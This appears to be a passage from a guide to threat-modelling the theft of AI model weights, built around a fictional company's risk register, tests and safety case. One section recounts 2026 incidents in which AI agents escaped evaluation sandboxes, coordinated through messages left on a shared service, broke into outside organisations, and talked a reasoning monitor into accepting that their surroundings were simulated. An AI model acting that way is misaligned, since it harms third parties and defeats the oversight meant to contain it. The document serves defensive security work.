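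P5 now has five measures, P6 has four, and P7 and P8 have three each, and each path has both kinds. The traffic cap does not protect the copy at the backup site, so P8 passes the rule by a wider margin than it should. The other four paths, P1, P3, P4 and P9, keep their existing controls until the next round, although the cap and the alerts also help with P4.

The only countermeasure for P10 so far is confidential computing. The team finds one more preventive measure, renting machines not shared with other customers, for another 3 points. Neither measure would limit a theft in progress, because the cloud provider controls the network the data would leave through. CloakLM is only a prototype, and TARA lets a team reject a measure that is not mature enough. Moving the service to Larkfield's own data centres would remove the provider's staff from the path, but it would take years and Larkfield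 would still employ technicians.

This leaves a coverage gap on one of the two highest-ranked paths against a state. Larkfield's eight measures come from SL2, SL3 and SL4, but they don't add up to SL4, which also requires four independent layers. The security lead writes the residual-risk statement, and the chief executive signs it:

> Larkfield accepts the risk that someone with physical access to its rented serving machines could copy its released model's weights. Confidential computing and unshared machines make this harder, but would not stop an attacker with a hardware probe or altered firmware. Larkfield cannot detect or slow such a theft. The security team puts the chance over the next twelve months at between 0.1 and 3 per cent, with little evidence for either figure. A thief could remove the model's safeguards, so part of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Larkfield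 keeps unreleased models and training checkpoints out of the rented regions. This acceptance expires after three months, or sooner if anyone demonstrates the attack on the same hardware or a tested measure to limit it becomes available.

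## Testing the threat model and keeping it current

Larkfield's chief executive has accepted a residual risk based on a register that nobody has checked. Thefts of weights are too rare for experience to show whether the register is right. Wynn acknowledged a similar difficulty in evaluating TARA. Defence programmes may take months or years to act on its recommendations, and they change their designs for many other reasons in the meantime. He thought the number of recommendations or analysed attacks was an inadequate measure of TARA's influence, which left only indirect signs, such as requests for training or a second assessment.

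### Four checks on the analysis

Larkfield can still check separate parts of its work:

| Check | Measure | First result |
|---|---|---|
| Testers attack the company | Share of successful routes that were on the list | 6 of 8 |
| Staff talk through an attack on paper | Time from the first alert until someone stops the transfer | 50 minutes |
| Owners test the registered assumptions | Share tested on time, and share that failed | 7 of 8 tested, none failed |
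| A second team scores the same paths | Share of pairs that both teams put in the same order | 24 of 30 |

For the first check, Larkfield hires ten testers for six weeks and gives them an employee's account and an AI agent's account. It doesn't show them the register, because they would tend to attack what was in it. The testers succeed by eight different routes, either reaching a full set of weights or getting an altered model approved.

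Two of the routes were not on the list. In one, the testers used the agent's account to find a backup program's password in a configuration file, then used the password to read a checkpoint. In the other, they won approval for an altered checkpoint by attaching a different checkpoint's test report. The team had identified this second scenario with STPA-Sec but forgot to copy it into the register.

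Larkfield does not count the first of these as P5, the stolen login, because most of the countermeasures recorded for P5 would not apply to it, and Larkfield counts a route as listed only if they would. The route could arguably be counted as P5, which would raise the share from 75 to 88 per cent. The sample is also small. Even if all eight routes had been listed, the list might, at 95 per cent confidence, cover only 69 per cent of the routes such testers could find. Ten people working for six weeks resemble a criminal group, so the result is hardly evidence about malicious firmware (P7).

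In the paper exercise, a moderator reads out the stages of an attack and staff explain what they would see and do. In the scenario, the cap on the training cluster's traffic has failed and a 2 TB transfer has begun at night. The transfer would finish in 27 minutes, but the participants need 50 to stop it, mostly because the engineer on duty is unsure whether she may disconnect the cluster.

Eight assumptions remain in the register, since A6 lapsed when the contractors left. Larkfield cannot test A1, which concerns the memory of its rented machines. The other seven passed their tests, but the tests may have been too easy. Larkfield can find out by planting a fault, such as an unapproved network connection, and seeing whether the weekly check catches it.

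The second team works from the same diagrams without seeing the first team's grades. Of the 30 pairs of paths that neither team scored as a tie, the teams would order about 15 the same way by guessing. Agreement on 24 shows that the method is fairly repeatable, but not that either team is right. The teams then discuss the six pairs they ordered differently.

A second team can also help estimate how many paths both teams missed. Suppose it independently lists ten paths, eight of which match the original twelve. If the teams' chances of finding each path were unrelated, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one path is missing from both. Teams with similar training overlook similar things, so the number missing is probably higher.

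### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their ability to attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that OpenAI had cut off from the internet and tested. But the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that was connected to the internet and had flaws nobody knew about.

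The agents left one another messages on the shared service and pooled their discoveries, although OpenAI had also assumed that agents with separate tasks would work separately. Larkfield treated the 200 lone hackers' attempts as independent, so the resulting estimate would be too low for attackers who share what they learn.

OpenAI found the activity through an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over an outage the agents had caused, but those leading the response did not know about the messages. The service was rebuilt and the tests resumed at their direction, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet. A repaired control therefore needs as much testing as the original. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs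 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings.

OpenAI has since built stronger network barriers, so that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet. It also requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In Larkfield's paper exercise, a pause at 30 minutes would still come three minutes too late. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it has the benefit of hindsight, having improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

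Two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found break-ins at three outside organisations. Isolation had failed here too, but for the simpler reason that the internet connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. The scope was also poorly defined, because the instructions told the models that they had no internet access but never stated which systems they could attack. According to OpenAI, AISI likewise identified unclear rules on internet use as a possible cause of an incident in its own tests.

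The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known, in April, had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It went undetected until August, when Anthropic found it while collecting records for outside investigators. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

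Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Outside testers must now check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions rather than descriptions. A monitor must also watch each run and end it if the model goes out of scope.

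However, monitors can repeat a model's mistakes. Anthropic found that one new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that most worried the company. The model had produced an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted it. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

Larkfield would probably have missed the danger in all these cases, because its method starts from files that the company must not lose, and a test environment with fictional targets contains none. Anthropic concluded that it had to "change how we model such threats". Larkfield now treats every machine that runs an agent as a possible starting point for an attack, whatever the machine holds. This analysis still doesn't cover harm that Larkfield's agents might do to other companies, so the security lead opens a separate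 register for it.

### Events that reopen the analysis

The chief executive's signature expires every three months, but some events should not wait that long.

| Event | What it may overturn | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's model gains a skill, such as finding unknown software flaws | What its agents can do, and how much a state would want the weights | Choice of adversaries, scores and target security level |
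| Someone makes a new copy of the weights | A7, the list of places that hold weights | System diagram, attack tree and countermeasures for P8 |
| Larkfield takes on a new supplier | Who has access, and the removal of P2 if the supplier writes training examples | System diagram, eliminations and the scores of P4 and P7 |
| Another company reports an incident | Any assumption that Larkfield shares with it | The test of that assumption, then eliminations and likelihoods |
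| Attackers get better tools | Which attacks need a skilled team | Choice of adversaries, eliminations that rely on a control, and grades for sophistication |

Larkfield repeats only the affected steps because the cluster changes every week, and a team that restarted the whole analysis each time would never finish. It also ties each event to a task staff already do. For instance, the finance department cannot pay a new supplier until the security lead has seen the contract.

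Anthropic gives an example of the first event. In April 2026 it began a company-wide security effort, partly because it judged its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Although the effort started at the right time, it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

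A company should also revisit its threat model after an internal incident. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its tests. If it had also asked which assumption the outage contradicted, it might have kept the tests paused.

### Larkfield revises an entry

The testers used the backup program's password, which contradicts the purpose of A5. The agent held no credential for the checkpoint store, but it could obtain one. The weekly test kept passing because it searched the log for checkpoints opened by agents' accounts, and the log showed only the backup program opening them.

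| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption A5 | Agents hold no credentials for the checkpoint store | No agent can obtain a credential that reads weights from any file or service it can reach |
| Weekly test of A5 | Search the log for an agent opening a checkpoint | A test agent tries to obtain such a credential |
| Adversaries on P5 | Any outsider | Any outsider, or one of Larkfield's AI agents |
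| P5, difficulty of detection | 3 | 4 |
| P5, OC3 score | (5 + 3 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4.0, joint third | (5 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4.33, joint second |
| P5, OC4 score | (5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4.0, joint fifth | (5 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4.5, joint third |

The team raises the score for difficulty of detection because a backup program reads checkpoints at all hours. An employee's login from an unusual location might give some warning, but if an attacker uses the backup program's login, Larkfield can hope to notice only the transfer.

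The change affects the countermeasures more than the score. P5 had three preventive measures, and none of them works here. A program cannot use a hardware security key. Larkfield had cut the number of people who can read weights, but not the number of programs. The attacker also doesn't need a permission change, which two people would have to approve. Only the traffic cap and the alerts remain, which leaves a coverage gap because the rule requires three measures, with at least one of each kind.

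Larkfield closes the gap with two preventive measures. It replaces stored passwords with credentials that work for one job and then expire, and it reduces the number of programs that can read weights from eleven to four. When the testers try again, they fail. The team therefore raises P5's required sophistication from 2 to 3, which brings the OC3 score back to 4.0. The OC4 score stays at 4.5 because it doesn't depend on sophistication.

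### Evaluators and auditors

Outsiders may notice what Larkfield's staff have stopped seeing, but each one needs access, and an attacker could use that access as well. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out the risks for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They distinguish black-box access, in which an evaluator sends requests and reads replies, from grey-box access to some internal details and white-box access to everything, including the weights. They then rate how much each type of access would help with different kinds of harm. These are some of their ratings:

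| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Alteration of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | Medium | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | High | – | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | High | Medium | – |
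| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without this access. The ratings do not estimate likelihood, so Larkfield cannot add them to its scores. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, with support from Google, and call the ratings indicative. Some are debatable, such as the rating of no risk for leftover read access to a model's internals, since an evaluator whose account stayed open could keep copying weights.

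They also count a developer's threat models as sensitive data that could help an attacker choose targets. For example, the residual-risk statement in Larkfield's register records that the company could not detect a theft from its rented machines. The team therefore adds the register to its list of assets. An auditor may read the register on Larkfield's premises but not take a copy.

Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their task requires, with credentials that expire automatically, logs of each session and a security check before access begins. Larkfield's outside testing company already uses the model through software that does not release the weights, so the company can measure what the model does but cannot examine the weights for a backdoor. Larkfield would need to bring an evaluator into its own building for that.

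Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose going beyond tests of single models. Their auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims using confidential records, staff interviews and details of how it trains its models. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
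- **Level 2** examines the company as a whole and relies less on its own statements. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one stopped being true. New releases and serious incidents would trigger further reviews, and automated checks would monitor settings that change often. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in seeing it adopted, although the case for independent checks doesn't depend on who makes it.

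The reviews of the 2026 incidents show how much the terms of access matter. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. This period excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR states that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. However, a fair account of one week cannot establish why OpenAI missed the earlier signs. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators.

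### The threat model in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used them. Larkfield's case for storing an unreleased model on its training cluster looks like this:

1. **Claim.** Over the next three months, an adversary up to a stated level is unlikely to copy the model's weights.
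2. **Argument.** For every listed path to the weights, Larkfield can prevent the theft, or detect it before it finishes, or has accepted the remaining risk in writing.
3. **Evidence.** The register lists the paths, and the testers' results show how well the measures worked.
4. **Assumptions.** The argument needs A2 (one logged gateway), A5 (no credentials for agents), A7 (no uncounted copies) and A8 (no unrecorded removal of disks).

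The second step depends mostly on the threat model, because a claim about "every listed path" doesn't cover paths missing from the list. The case therefore has to report that two of the testers' eight routes were missing. Uncertainty about the assumptions also compounds. If the team is 95 per cent sure of each of the four assumptions, and they are independent, the team can be only 81 per cent sure that all of them are true.

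Larkfield wanted to make the claim for foreign intelligence services (OC4), but the evidence supports it only for criminal groups and insiders (OC3). Firmware tests cover only a sample of devices, and the testers had far fewer resources than a state. For the released model in the rented regions, Larkfield cannot make the claim even for OC3, because a technician with a hardware probe could defeat the measures on P10.

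Someone who didn't write the case should argue against it before the chief executive relies on it, since its writer wanted it to succeed. Larkfield gives this job to a member of the second scoring team. She points out that the claim depended on A5, which was false until the testers' second attempt failed, so the company had no valid case for storing the model on the cluster during those weeks.
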